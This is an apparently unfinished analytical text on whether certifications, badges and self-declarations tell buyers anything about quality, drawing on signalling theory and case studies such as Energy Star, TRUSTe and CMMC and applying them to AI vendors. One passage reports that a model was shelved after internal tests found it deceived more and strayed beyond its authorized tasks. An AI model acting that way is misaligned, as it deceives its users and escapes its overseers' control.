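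If the required amount of education is y, it costs a weak worker y and a strong worker y/2. The weak worker skips the education if 2 − y is less than 1, so y must be above 1. The strong worker gets it if 2 − y/2 is more than 1, so y must be below 2. When y is between 1 and 2, the employer can tell the two groups apart perfectly, even though the education has taught nobody anything useful.

A fee alone can't make a badge informative. If a badge costs every vendor $20,000 and brings in $100,000 of extra business, good and bad vendors will both buy it and its likelihood ratio will be 1. Raising the fee to $90,000 would increase the certifier's income but leave the ratio at 1. With a real test, a vendor whose agent leaks customer data has to fix the agent before it can pass. If the repairs cost $150,000, that vendor won't apply. If they cost less and the vendor makes them, customers get a better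 product, whereas the degree in Spence's model didn't make the worker more productive.

Requiring more education can leave strong workers worse off without telling the employer anything more. For example, a strong worker is left with 1.45 after the cost of education at y = 1.1, but only 1.05 at y = 1.9, and the employer learns the same thing in both cases. A certification scheme could likewise add paperwork for years, at the good vendors' expense, without giving buyers any more information.

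Spence's condition can fail for AI badges because the difficulty of getting a badge may depend on something other than the quality the buyer cares about. Spence notes that a signal can work for one kind of ability and not for another. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, is easiest to get for a company that already documents its decisions well, regardless of its product's quality. Company size also matters, since a $50,000 audit is a trivial expense for OpenAI and a serious one for a ten-person startup, whichever has the safer product.

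The model also relies on employers finding out how good their workers are some time after hiring them, and then correcting their beliefs about education. But a customer may never find out that a vendor kept recordings it had promised to delete. Where such failures stay hidden, buyers can keep trusting an uninformative badge for a long time.

### Why silence can count against a seller

In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom separately showed that sellers may reveal their quality without a certifier. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may keep quiet, but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller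 promises nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Every seller with at least one apple therefore has a reason to label the box accurately.

This argument, often called unraveling, depends on several conditions. The seller must know the quality, and buyers must know that the seller knows it. Describing the quality and checking the description must cost almost nothing, and lying must be impossible or pointless. Buyers must also be suspicious enough to assume the worst. Grossman warns that the result does not hold when disclosure is costly.

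Several of these assumptions are doubtful for AI products. Disclosure can be expensive, partly because, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues noted, an honest list of weaknesses helps competitors and people who might sue. Some vendors also have nothing to disclose because they have never run the test. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) summarizes earlier work showing that sellers with bad results can then hide among sellers with no results.

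Suppose that 40 of the 100 vendors have never tested their agents against hostile prompts. The other 60 have, and the 36 with good results publish them, while the 24 with bad results stay silent. If 60% of the untested agents are adequate, then 24 of the 64 silent vendors have an adequate agent. A silent vendor's agent therefore still has a 38% chance of being adequate, compared with zero in the apple-box example.

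In Milgrom's version of the argument, a salesman knows several facts about a product and may withhold some but can't misreport any. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters. But if the buyer can take in only a few facts, Milgrom shows that the salesman may report just the most favorable ones. A trust page with a row of badges resembles this second case. The buyer can infer that whatever the vendor left out is probably no better than the weakest item shown, but doesn't learn all the relevant facts.

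A fixed questionnaire such as STAR's partly solves this problem, because a blank or evasive answer is easier to notice than a missing paragraph on a trust page. It does not stop a vendor from answering falsely.

Grossman also considers the case where a seller cannot prove quality but poor quality later shows up as a breakdown. A warranty can then replace the proof. Suppose an AI vendor promises each customer $100,000 if its agent leaks their data. If a good agent has a 2% chance of leaking and a bad one 20%, the promise costs the good vendor an average of $2,000 per customer and the bad vendor $20,000. In Grossman's model, buyers become suspicious of any seller who offers less than full cover.

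That model assumes the customer can't affect the chance of a breakdown. AI customers can, by connecting an agent to systems it should never reach or by ignoring its warnings, so even a careful vendor has good reasons to limit its warranty. Grossman thought the seller should normally provide the cover, so that its terms differ from seller to seller, but allowed that an outside insurer could serve the same purpose if it knew each seller's quality and priced accordingly. On this view, AIUC's insurance for certified agents would give buyers information if they could see the premiums.

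### What a monopoly certifier reveals

Sellers who can't prove their quality themselves may pay a certifier to do it. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that a certifier with no competitors may do best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard, while still capturing a large share of the gains from trade.

Celik and Strausz set out a simple case in which a certificate contains no information about quality. Suppose, for illustration, that products are worth anything from $0 to $1,000 to buyers, spread evenly, and cost nothing to supply. The certifier charges $499 and gives a certificate to anyone who pays. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, so a seller without one would earn nothing, and every seller whose product is worth anything buys one. Buyers then pay $500 for a certified product because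 that is the average value. Each seller keeps $1, and the certifier gets the rest. Buyers know no more about quality than they did before the certifier arrived.

While the certifier charges every seller the same fee, it has little reason to grade more precisely. More precise grades would be worth a lot to the best sellers and very little to the worst, who would stop paying. In *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, Pollrich and Strausz (2023) found that a certifier could reveal everything and make the same profit if its fee depended on the result. With a flat fee, it has to group some good and bad sellers together to make that profit. But fees that rise with the result reward the certifier for giving good results.

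Lizzeri's result assumes that sellers already know their own quality, so the certifier can't tell them anything new. Celik and Strausz drop this assumption, which makes their model a better match for AI. Their certifier can offer several packages at different prices and run tests that produce information new to everyone, including the seller. They find that the most profitable set of packages fully reveals what sellers already know, because each seller's choice of package reveals it, but that the certifier deliberately tests less than it could.

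A thorough test is worth most to vendors who are confident of passing. If the certifier put one in its cheap package, those vendors would buy it and stop paying for the expensive package, so the certifier keeps the cheap one vague. Vendors of AI agents often don't know how well their products resist attack, so the theory predicts too little of the kind of testing that buyers most need.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI certification. No certifier has a monopoly, even if only AIUC can issue an AIUC-1 certificate, and Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to disclose everything they learn about quality. Most buyers also don't seem to treat an uncertified AI product as worthless. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 520 people, in which telling participants that an automated financial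 adviser was certified had almost no effect on most of the outcomes measured. A certifier has much less power over sellers if buyers ignore its certificates.

A certificate can also be vague for reasons other than greed. Asseyer and Weksler show that a regulator who wants buyers to know as much as possible may prefer a coarser grade, because a very precise one lets the certifier charge a high fee that only some sellers will pay. They point out that Energy Star, the energy-efficiency label, has only a few grades and covers 96% of the American dishwasher market, while only about half of US municipal bonds come with a detailed credit rating. This fits the theory, but dishwashers and bonds differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much.

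Sellers have their own reasons to like simple badges. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) conclude in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that pass/fail tests will probably dominate a market when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a higher pass standard would leave buyers better informed. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) observe in *Coarse Grades* that pass/fail certifiers typically keep exact test results confidential. A vendor with a good result still has good reason to show it to a buyer who asks.

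### When a false claim pays

Grossman and Milgrom both assumed that sellers tell the truth, and Grossman relied on anti-fraud laws and guarantees to keep them honest. Whether a buyer should give any weight to a vendor's own statement therefore depends on what happens to vendors who lie.

Suppose a false claim earns a vendor G. Someone detects it with probability p, and the vendor then suffers a loss L, which includes fines, damages, refunds and lost customers. The vendor makes G − pL on average from the claim, so lying is unprofitable if p is greater than G/L. If G is $300,000 and L is $2 million, the chance of detection must exceed 15% for the vendor to lose money on average.

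This assumes the vendor keeps the $300,000 even when it is caught. If it has to give the money back on top of the $2 million, lying becomes unprofitable at a detection rate of about 13%.

"Detection" has to include every step from suspicion to punishment. If there is a 40% chance that someone notices a false claim, a 50% chance that they can then prove it false, and a 50% chance that a court or customer then penalizes the vendor, the combined chance is 10%. The false claim is still profitable at that rate, and the loss would have to exceed $3 million to deter it.

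A vendor also cannot lose more than it has. If a startup's entire business is worth $1 million, a $2 million penalty deters it no more than a $1 million penalty would, so the chance of detection has to exceed 30%. For the same reason, a claim from a company with a valuable name and many repeat customers is usually more believable than the same claim from a company that may not exist next year. The condition also assumes that vendors calculate carefully. Some will overestimate their chances of getting away with a false claim, and many false claims are probably honest mistakes by people in marketing.

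### When a self-declaration can inform

The threat of punishment raises the likelihood ratio by deterring bad vendors from making false claims. If vendors in the same market, with 60 good products and 40 bad ones, can safely lie about meeting a standard, all 100 declare that they meet it and the buyer's confidence stays at 60%. If the threat of punishment keeps three-quarters of the bad vendors quiet, 60 good vendors and 10 bad ones make the declaration, and the buyer's confidence rises to 86%. The lax outside scheme raised it to only 64%, so a self-declaration with real penalties can give a buyer more information than a badge from an undemanding third party.

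Penalties can also deter honest vendors from making a claim if the standard is too vague for them to be sure they meet it. If half of the good vendors keep quiet for this reason, the buyer's confidence falls to 75%. So the claim has to be precise enough for outsiders to prove it false and for honest vendors to make it safely. Grossman's example of a claim that is too imprecise is a doctor's statement that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A vendor's claim that its AI is "responsible" has the same problem.

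A precise claim is not enough if the vendor is guessing. A vendor that hasn't tested its agent against prompt injection may sincerely claim that the agent resists it and still be wrong. A penalty for lying won't improve the vendor's knowledge, but one that also covers careless claims might persuade it to run the test first.

Someone outside the company must also be able to check the claim and have a reason to do so. A vendor could publish 1,000 test prompts and state that a named version of its agent refused at least 980 of them. Any customer or competitor with access to that version could rerun the test in an afternoon, and a competitor would benefit from finding a lower number. The claim would still cover only those prompts, which the vendor chose and could have trained the agent to refuse.

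A promise to delete customer recordings within 30 days is just as precise, and the vendor knows whether it keeps it. But a broken promise may come to light only through a leak, a lawsuit or a former employee. If the chance of that is 2% and the vendor gains $300,000 from the promise, breaking it is profitable unless exposure would cost the vendor more than $15 million. Few vendors face a loss of that size over one sentence on a trust page, so for claims of this kind a buyer has much more to gain from an assessor who can inspect the vendor's systems.

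## Self-declarations that nobody checks

For most of its first 18 years, Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, relied on figures that manufacturers supplied about their own goods. In 2009, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tried to get the label with invented figures. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how they set up four fake manufacturers using only websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy (DOE), which run the program, accepted all four as partners within two weeks and never called or visited them. The fake firms could download the logos before any of their products were approved.

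The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist, with energy figures written to meet the program's requirements. Energy Star certified 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within a day. One approved product was described as a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system handled that application, and EPA officials thought that probably nobody had read the description. Another was submitted as a room air cleaner, but its maker's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

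Only four of the 20 products required verification by an outside party. Energy Star rejected a ventilating fan after finding that the laboratory named in the application had never tested it, and a light bulb because no accredited laboratory had certified it. For a string of decorative lights, the investigators sent results from an invented laboratory and got no reply. The fourth product, the air cleaner, lacked a required safety file number on its form, so officials asked whether it met the standard and accepted an email saying that it did.

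### What a 75% pass rate does to a badge

If 75% of bad products get a label, its likelihood ratio can't be higher than 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33, even if every good product gets it. In a market where 60% of products are adequate, such a label would raise a buyer's confidence that a product is adequate from 60% to at most 67%. Excluding the three applications that went unanswered, Energy Star approved 15 out of 17. That limits the ratio to 1.13 and the buyer's confidence to 63%.

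The result also depended heavily on whether the product needed outside verification. Of the 16 that did not, Energy Star approved 14, left two unanswered and rejected none. On this evidence, reviewing the manufacturer's own figures did not stop false claims that were written to pass. Of the four that needed verification by an outside laboratory, Energy Star rejected two and approved one, though these numbers are very small.

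### Fake products and real bad ones

GAO's products came from people who intended to lie and had no real business at risk. Many real manufacturers of inefficient refrigerators would not apply for the label, or would report honest figures and fail. A real company's competitors can also buy its product and test it. Energy Star officials told GAO that they relied on this testing by competitors and on their own tests of popular products already on sale. GAO could not try out those controls because its products never went on sale.

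The officials also thought the law against false statements would deter cheats. But the warning on the application forms cited the wrong title of the US Code, and some forms had no warning.

For these reasons, GAO's 75% may overstate how many real bad products carried the label. But a company trying to cheat would be more careful than GAO was. Reviewers who learned to spot a gasoline-powered clock might still approve a refrigerator whose efficiency was overstated by 15%.

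Tests of real products gave much better results. DOE (2012) reported on a pilot program, launched in 2010, in which five independent laboratories tested 239 labeled models of seven kinds of household appliance. The laboratories first tested one unit of each model, and in 44 models (18%) that unit performed more than 5% worse than Energy Star required. After testing more units of some of these models, DOE found that 12 met the requirement, and it referred 24, or 10% of the total, to EPA. It did not test more units of the other eight because they were no longer on sale or had gone straight to EPA for possible enforcement. Even if all eight had failed, the total would be only 13%.

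Outside certification became compulsory only in 2011, so most of these models presumably got their labels on the manufacturer's word. Most manufacturers therefore told the truth, or nearly so, for reasons that had little to do with the review, which approved almost anything. A buyer in 2010 could rely on the label fairly well but had little protection against a manufacturer willing to lie. The pilot does not give a likelihood ratio because DOE tested no unlabeled models for comparison.

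Accuracy also varied a lot by product. All 19 water heaters passed the first test, while 26% of room air conditioners and 28% of freezers missed the requirement by more than 5%. A buyer who knew only the average would have trusted freezer labels too much.

### How Energy Star moved to outside testing

EPA and DOE had agreed on wider testing in September 2009, before GAO published its results, but the publicity probably made them act faster. By April 10, 2010, the agencies had stopped approving new products through self-certification and the automated system (Wendt, *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, 2010). Staff now had to review every product, and manufacturers had to back up their results with reports from independent laboratories. Full third-party certification took effect on January 1, 2011 (GAO, *Energy Star*, 2011).

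An EPA-recognized certification body must now certify a product's performance data before the manufacturer can use the ENERGY STAR label. EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products* reports more than 20 of these bodies and more than 500 recognized laboratories. The certification bodies also test some products already on sale. EPA disqualifies models that fail and searches online for sellers who still display the logo with them.

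These later tests have found fairly few failures. The overall compliance rate was 93% in 2012, according to Contracting Business' *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013). In 2014, certification bodies tested 2,070 products and EPA disqualified 58 models, according to a webinar Energy Star (2015) gave to those bodies. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) gives a compliance rate of 94% for 2023, with 1,218 models tested and 74 disqualified.

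Lighting accounted for 45 of the 74 disqualifications in 2023 but only about a tenth of the models tested. All other products had 29 disqualifications against nearly 1,100 tests, or about 3%. This comparison is approximate because some of the disqualified models may have failed a test in an earlier year. EPA now watches bulb manufacturers with high failure rates more closely. Outside certification doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the disqualified bulbs had been through it.

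It is hard to say how much of the improvement since 2010 came from the reform, because the two sets of tests covered different products and used different rules for failure. Room air conditioners allow a closer comparison. DOE referred 13 of 77 models to EPA after the pilot, while in 2023 certification bodies tested 20 and EPA disqualified none. If the earlier rate had still applied, the chance of a clean result on all 20 would have been only about 2%. The 94% is also not an estimate for all labeled products. According to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category*, the agency may nominate up to half of the models for testing, and the rest are picked at random. If EPA nominates models it suspects, the compliance rate across all labeled products is higher than 94%.

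These arrangements could change again. *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026) reports that DOE and EPA finalized a plan for Energy Star's transition in September 2026.

### Green claims in the European Union

An Energy Star claim is precise enough for a laboratory to test, but many environmental claims on European products are much vaguer. *Environmental claims in the EU* (McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues, 2020), a survey for the European Commission, reports two sets of results that are easy to confuse.

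The first part looked at how common misleading claims are. Evaluators examined about 2,900 randomly selected web shop pages and advertisements in 15 countries. They found an explicit environmental claim, meaning words or a logo, on 35% of them. About 23% of all items had at least one claim that seemed unclear, ambiguous, inaccurate or hard to verify. So roughly two-thirds of the items with an explicit claim had a potentially misleading one.

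In the second part, legal experts spent about a day on each of 150 claims, reading the companies' websites and sometimes contacting the producers. They judged 80 of the claims (53.3%) misleading. They found 61 unsubstantiated, 54 unclear and 47 inaccurate, and many claims failed in more than one way. McGuinn and colleagues wanted interesting cases, so they had favored claims that the first group of evaluators already considered misleading. The 53.3% figure therefore doesn't apply to green claims in general.

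Nevertheless, it became the better-known figure. The European Commission's *Consumer protection* cites it in support of new rules against greenwashing. European Commission (2021) reported a separate review of 344 claims, which also focused on those that already looked dubious. In more than half of them, the trader had not given consumers enough information to judge whether the claim was accurate.

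Twelve of the 80 claims judged misleading were accurate and well supported, and failed only because their wording was vague. For example, a milk described as "naturally from Ireland" was organic, but shoppers could not tell that from the phrase. Other claims were wrong. A detergent maker advertised bottles of 100% recycled plastic, but its own website gave the figure as 50%. A package of pasta was labeled "certified GMO-free", which referred only to the feed of the chickens that laid the eggs. The check was real but covered only a small part of what a buyer would assume, as with the AI vendor that listed its data center's ISO 27001 certificate.

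Evaluators in the first part found written claims on 30% of items and potentially misleading ones on 21%, compared with 16% and 5% for logos. They flagged no labels from national or regional public schemes, although such labels appeared on only about 1% of items. This fits the idea that published rules and outside checks make a claim more reliable. However, the evaluators judged claims mostly by how they looked, so they might have trusted an official-looking logo whether or not it deserved it.

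### Privacy labels in app stores

Apple and Google require app developers to fill in a short label describing what data an app collects and why. These self-declarations follow a fixed format, so vagueness is less of a problem than with green claims. An outsider can also run the app and see what data it sends.

In a 2023 study called *Lalaine*, Yue Xiao and colleagues checked Apple's app privacy labels against what apps did. Their software examined an app's code, recorded the data the app sent out while running, worked out the likely purpose, and compared the results with the label. They analyzed 5,102 iPhone apps and found that mismatches were common. Some developers had left out data that their apps collected, and others had listed the data but gave the wrong purpose or only some of the purposes.

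Many of these errors may be unintentional. Developers often build apps with advertising and analytics code from other companies, and may not know everything this code collects. Similarly, an AI vendor that builds on another company's model may not know how long that company keeps customers' prompts.

*See No Evil*, also from 2023, examined Google's labels for 20 popular free apps and 20 popular paid ones. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, gave 16 apps the grade "Poor", 15 "Needs Improvement" and six "OK", while three had no completed label. But Mozilla compared each label with the app's privacy policy and did not measure what the app did. Google objected that a privacy policy often covers all of a company's products, while the label covers one app. The objection is reasonable and makes Mozilla's results weaker evidence than Xiao's. Mozilla's criticism of the form is stronger.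 Google's definition of "sharing" excludes data that a developer passes to its service providers, so a developer can answer correctly and still give users the wrong impression.

### Defense contractors that scored themselves

US defense contractors often hold sensitive but unclassified military information. To protect it, they must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the US standards institute. Since late 2020, the Defense Department has required many contractors to score themselves and enter the result in a government database. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for most requirements it hasn't met, depending on their importance, so a score can be as low as −203.

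The department already had reason to doubt contractors' assurances. In 2019 its inspector general audited a group of contractors and found that they did not consistently use multifactor authentication, enforce strong passwords or fix known weaknesses, although their contracts required these protections.

MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. According to the Justice Department's March 2025 announcement, MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations of violating the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

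The two scores are 246 points apart on a scale that spans 313. A company with 104 points can be missing only six points' worth of requirements, so a disagreement over one or two controls cannot explain the gap. However, prosecutors chose this case, so it does not show how wrong a typical contractor's score is. If MORSECORP hired the consultant and controlled its work, the second score was also first-party under the ISO/IEC definition. A company can apparently learn a lot from a self-assessment if the assessor is willing to report bad news.

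The department's response is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it is phasing into contracts. The first phase, which began on November 10, 2025, relied mainly on self-assessments. Under the schedule, new contracts involving more sensitive information will generally require a certificate from an outside assessor from November 10, 2026, and the full rollout is due in November 2028. A certificate lasts three years, and a senior company official must affirm every year that the company still meets the requirements.

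CMMC still allows self-declaration. The department expected about 63% of the companies covered to need only the lowest level, at which a contractor checks itself each year against 15 basic requirements. It reserves outside assessors mostly for contractors whose failures would do more harm, which seems sensible given the limited supply of assessors.

### When a self-assessment costs the seller

A company's own tests are more believable when the company acts on a bad result. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model deceived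 more and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

OpenAI gave up a product launch because of this result. A company that only wanted a favorable rating could have released the model and published a milder account of the tests. The decision also makes a later pass from OpenAI somewhat more informative. If a developer's tests have never stopped a release, outsiders can't tell whether its models are all good or its tests are impossible to fail. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision showed that a model can fail OpenAI's tests and that the company will sometimes act on the result.

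However, one shelved model does not show how many unsafe ones would be released. OpenAI may also have lost less by shelving the model than it seems, because releasing a deceptive model could have brought lawsuits and angry customers, and it had GPT-6.2 Astra ready in November. Buyers still depend on OpenAI to choose the tests and set the standard. They have good reason to believe the bad news about GPT-6.1 Astra, but they need more evidence to believe a favorable statement about its successor.

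### The case for self-declaration

The cost of outside checks is hardest on small companies. The Defense Department estimated that a small contractor would spend about $37,000 over three years on a CMMC self-assessment at the middle level, and about $105,000 if it needed an outside certificate. Energy Star's reform also drew complaints about cost, and some of the 23 manufacturers GAO interviewed in 2011 said the expense of third-party certification might lead them to take part less. Many of the program's partners also said they needed the label to sell in many markets. If so, a small manufacturer that can't afford the tests may lose customers even when its product is efficient.

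Self-declaration is also faster than outside assessment. Energy Star used to list a refrigerator within a day, while an AIUC-1 assessment takes weeks. Speed matters for AI products because they can change every few weeks. A vendor can update its own statement on the day it switches to a new model, but an outside certificate may describe the old model for months.

DOE's pilot gives some support to self-declaration, since most of the labeled appliances performed about as claimed. If most sellers are honest, testing every product before sale means paying to confirm many true claims. It is cheaper to accept the declarations and test a random sample afterwards. In some Energy Star categories, such as boilers, certification bodies must test at least 10% of models each year. If a scheme picked 10% at random every year, a model on sale for three years would have a 27% chance of being tested at least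 once. Cheating would then be unprofitable if getting caught cost more than about 3.7 times what the seller gained by cheating. EPA uses these checks in addition to certification before sale, but they could also support self-declarations.

Random checks work only if the test can show that a claim is false. They would suit claims about a boiler's efficiency or an AI agent's resistance to hostile prompts. To check a promise to delete recordings, the scheme would also need a right to inspect the vendor's systems, and the checks would cost more.

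Fines are also least effective against small sellers, which benefit most from self-declaration. A scheme could instead remove a vendor's listing after a failed check and tell the vendor's customers. Some Energy Star partners said that a company can't sell in many markets without that label. If the same were true of the scheme's listing, these penalties would deter a small vendor better than a fine it could never pay.

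## How sellers choose among schemes

A seller that wants outside backing for a claim can decide whether to apply to an assurance scheme and which one to choose. Both decisions can weaken a badge, even when the assessors follow their own rules. If sellers with more to hide are keener to apply, a scheme starts with worse applicants than the market as a whole, a problem known as adverse selection. When several schemes compete, a seller that could pass a hard check may choose an easy one.

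### Who bought the TRUSTe seal

In the 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites, and Microsoft and eBay displayed its logo. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it. Edelman compared a large American internet provider's list of more than 500,000 popular sites with seal issuers' membership lists and with ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites automatically.

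SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' downloadable programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned them for spyware. Other tests checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

| | Rated good | Rated bad | Share rated bad |
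|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe had certified 0.38% of the bad sites but only 0.17% of the good ones. The odds that a site was bad were therefore about 2.2 times as high with the seal (1 to 17) as without it (1 to 39). The seal should have made a visitor slightly more suspicious, although about 95% of the sites that carried it were good.

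Popular sites might be both safer and more likely to have a seal, which would distort the comparison, so Edelman controlled for each site's traffic and whether its address ended in .com or .org. This reduced the estimated effect of the seal by about a fifth. Complicated sites can also fail in more ways than simple ones, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The effect was then about half its original size, but still negative and statistically significant.

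SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe also measured different things. TRUSTe required a site to disclose what information it collected and how it used that information, but did not limit how much email the site sent. Maxmoolah.com, which offered "free" gifts, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share addresses, and a single address entered there received 485 messages in a week. A site like that could have followed TRUSTe's rules. Some of the 50 bad sites may therefore reflect the seal's narrow rules rather than poor checking by TRUSTe, though either way the seal misled visitors who took it as a sign of a decent business.

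TRUSTe also checked little, relying mainly on applicants' self-assessments and users' complaints. Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in ten years and required no member to make changes in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onward. A reputable company might gain little from the seal, which cost up to $7,999 a year, but a company that visitors had reason to distrust could gain a lot.

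If buyers learned quickly, such a seal would soon be worthless and sites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that buyers learn slowly, so good early members build a reputation that worse members can later exploit. The membership records fit this explanation. None of TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 were bad, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The last figure is lower than 5.4%, presumably because it includes members that were not on the internet provider's list. But Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so every site was judged by its later behavior. A site that was honest in 2000 and turned bad afterward therefore counts as bad throughout.

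### Testing TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe rejected the findings when a draft appeared in 2006. In a blog post, it wrote that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every site it certified had first needed to change its policies, practices or website (TRUSTe, 2006). Years later, TRUSTe settled a federal case over checks it had skipped.

A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which applicants failed. If TRUSTe refused only bad sites, the most favorable assumption for it, then of every 100 applicants it would have turned away 12 bad ones and certified 88, about five of them bad. In total, 17% of applicants would have been bad, nearly seven times the rate among sites without the seal. TRUSTe's check would have been fairly good, catching about 70% of the bad applicants, but so many applicants were bad that those who passed were still worse than average. If the refusals instead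 had nothing to do with quality, the check was useless and 5.4% of applicants were bad. Either way, bad sites were more likely than good ones to apply. The calculation is rough because it applies an average refusal rate to one year's members, but the 12% refusal rate does not show that the seal identified better sites.

The required changes are also weak evidence, because rewording a privacy policy would count as a change and TRUSTe didn't say how many applicants had to do more.

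TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor sometimes rated sites too harshly. But SiteAdvisor used the same software on sites with and without the seal. Harsh ratings could explain the gap only if 27 of the 50 bad ratings of sealed sites were wrong and no unsealed sites were wrongly rated bad. TRUSTe added that its own program would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". This is an awkward defense, because passing bad applicants damages a badge more than refusing good ones does.

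TRUSTe did find one real mistake. FunWebProducts, a toolbar distributor that Edelman had named, had never held the seal, and TRUSTe had put it on the public member list by accident. Edelman replies in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that six nearly identical sites from the same owner were also on the list. If all seven were among the 50 bad sites, removing them lowers the share of bad sites from 5.4% to 4.7%, still almost twice the rate among the rest.

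Two of the other companies Edelman named had left the program by then. Carolyn Hodge replied for TRUSTe in a comment under the post that some companies were no longer members because Edelman had pointed them out. So an outsider using automated tests had found members that TRUSTe had missed or tolerated in its own monitoring.

### A stricter seal that few sites wanted

BBBOnline, run by the Better Business Bureau, offered a rival privacy seal. An applicant had to belong to its local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. Edelman's list included 287 sites with this seal. Only three of them were bad, which gives the seal a likelihood ratio of about 2.4.

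The BBBOnline figure is much less certain than the TRUSTe figure. If sites with the BBBOnline seal had been exactly as safe as the rest, there would have been about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer bad sites among them. Edelman writes that the advantage also held among sites with forms or downloads, but the paper prints a negative coefficient for that test, which may be a misprint. The safest conclusion is that BBBOnline avoided the clear adverse selection that affected TRUSTe.

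BBBOnline's privacy seal program stayed small. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed to new applicants. The bureau's reliability seal had about 50,000 members, but the bureau scrutinized each one less. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal holders.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

TRUSTe sold its seal to any site that met its terms, but sellers can also get a badge by joining a trade association. The American chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1989, after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the program's ten principles and six codes of practice. The codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members assessed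 their own progress each year and did not need outside verification, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these, 130 were in the industry's self-regulation program in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted the toxic emissions that factories must report to the US government by how poisonous each chemical was, then compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

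Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other firms. They also polluted more than similar firms and worked in dirtier parts of the industry. This looks like the TRUSTe result, but the explanation may be different. Many members already belonged to the industry association when it made the program compulsory, so they hadn't chosen the program on its own merits. King and Lenox also found little sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier.

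Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models, they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison is limited because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The evidence that the program slowed members' improvement is therefore weak, and there is no evidence that it helped them.

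Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same years. A member could therefore credit Responsible Care for a large, real reduction, even though firms outside the program were improving at least as fast. A buyer would need figures for both groups to see this.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which others have judged highly successful. The nuclear program had far fewer members, and its association could share its findings with a government regulator, which once ordered a plant to shut down. Responsible Care was moving toward outside verification when they wrote. King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs usually have some outside pressure to discipline members and clear, impartial checks.

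### When an easier label enters the market

Sellers often have more than one scheme to choose from. In *Competing Environmental Labels*, Fischer and Lyon model a market in which an environmental group and an industry association each offer one label. The group sets its standard to maximize the total improvement across all firms, while the association sets its standard to maximize the industry's profits. They assume that buyers understand both labels perfectly and that neither label is ever awarded or withheld by mistake.

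In the main example, firms' costs of reducing environmental harm by one unit are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1. Buyers pay an extra ln(1 + s) for a product that meets standard s. A firm whose cost per unit is θ therefore gains ln(1 + s) − θs from a label with that standard. It applies for whichever of the two labels gives it the larger gain, or for neither if both would lose it money. The results for 100 firms are as follows.

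| | Group's label only | Industry's label only | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
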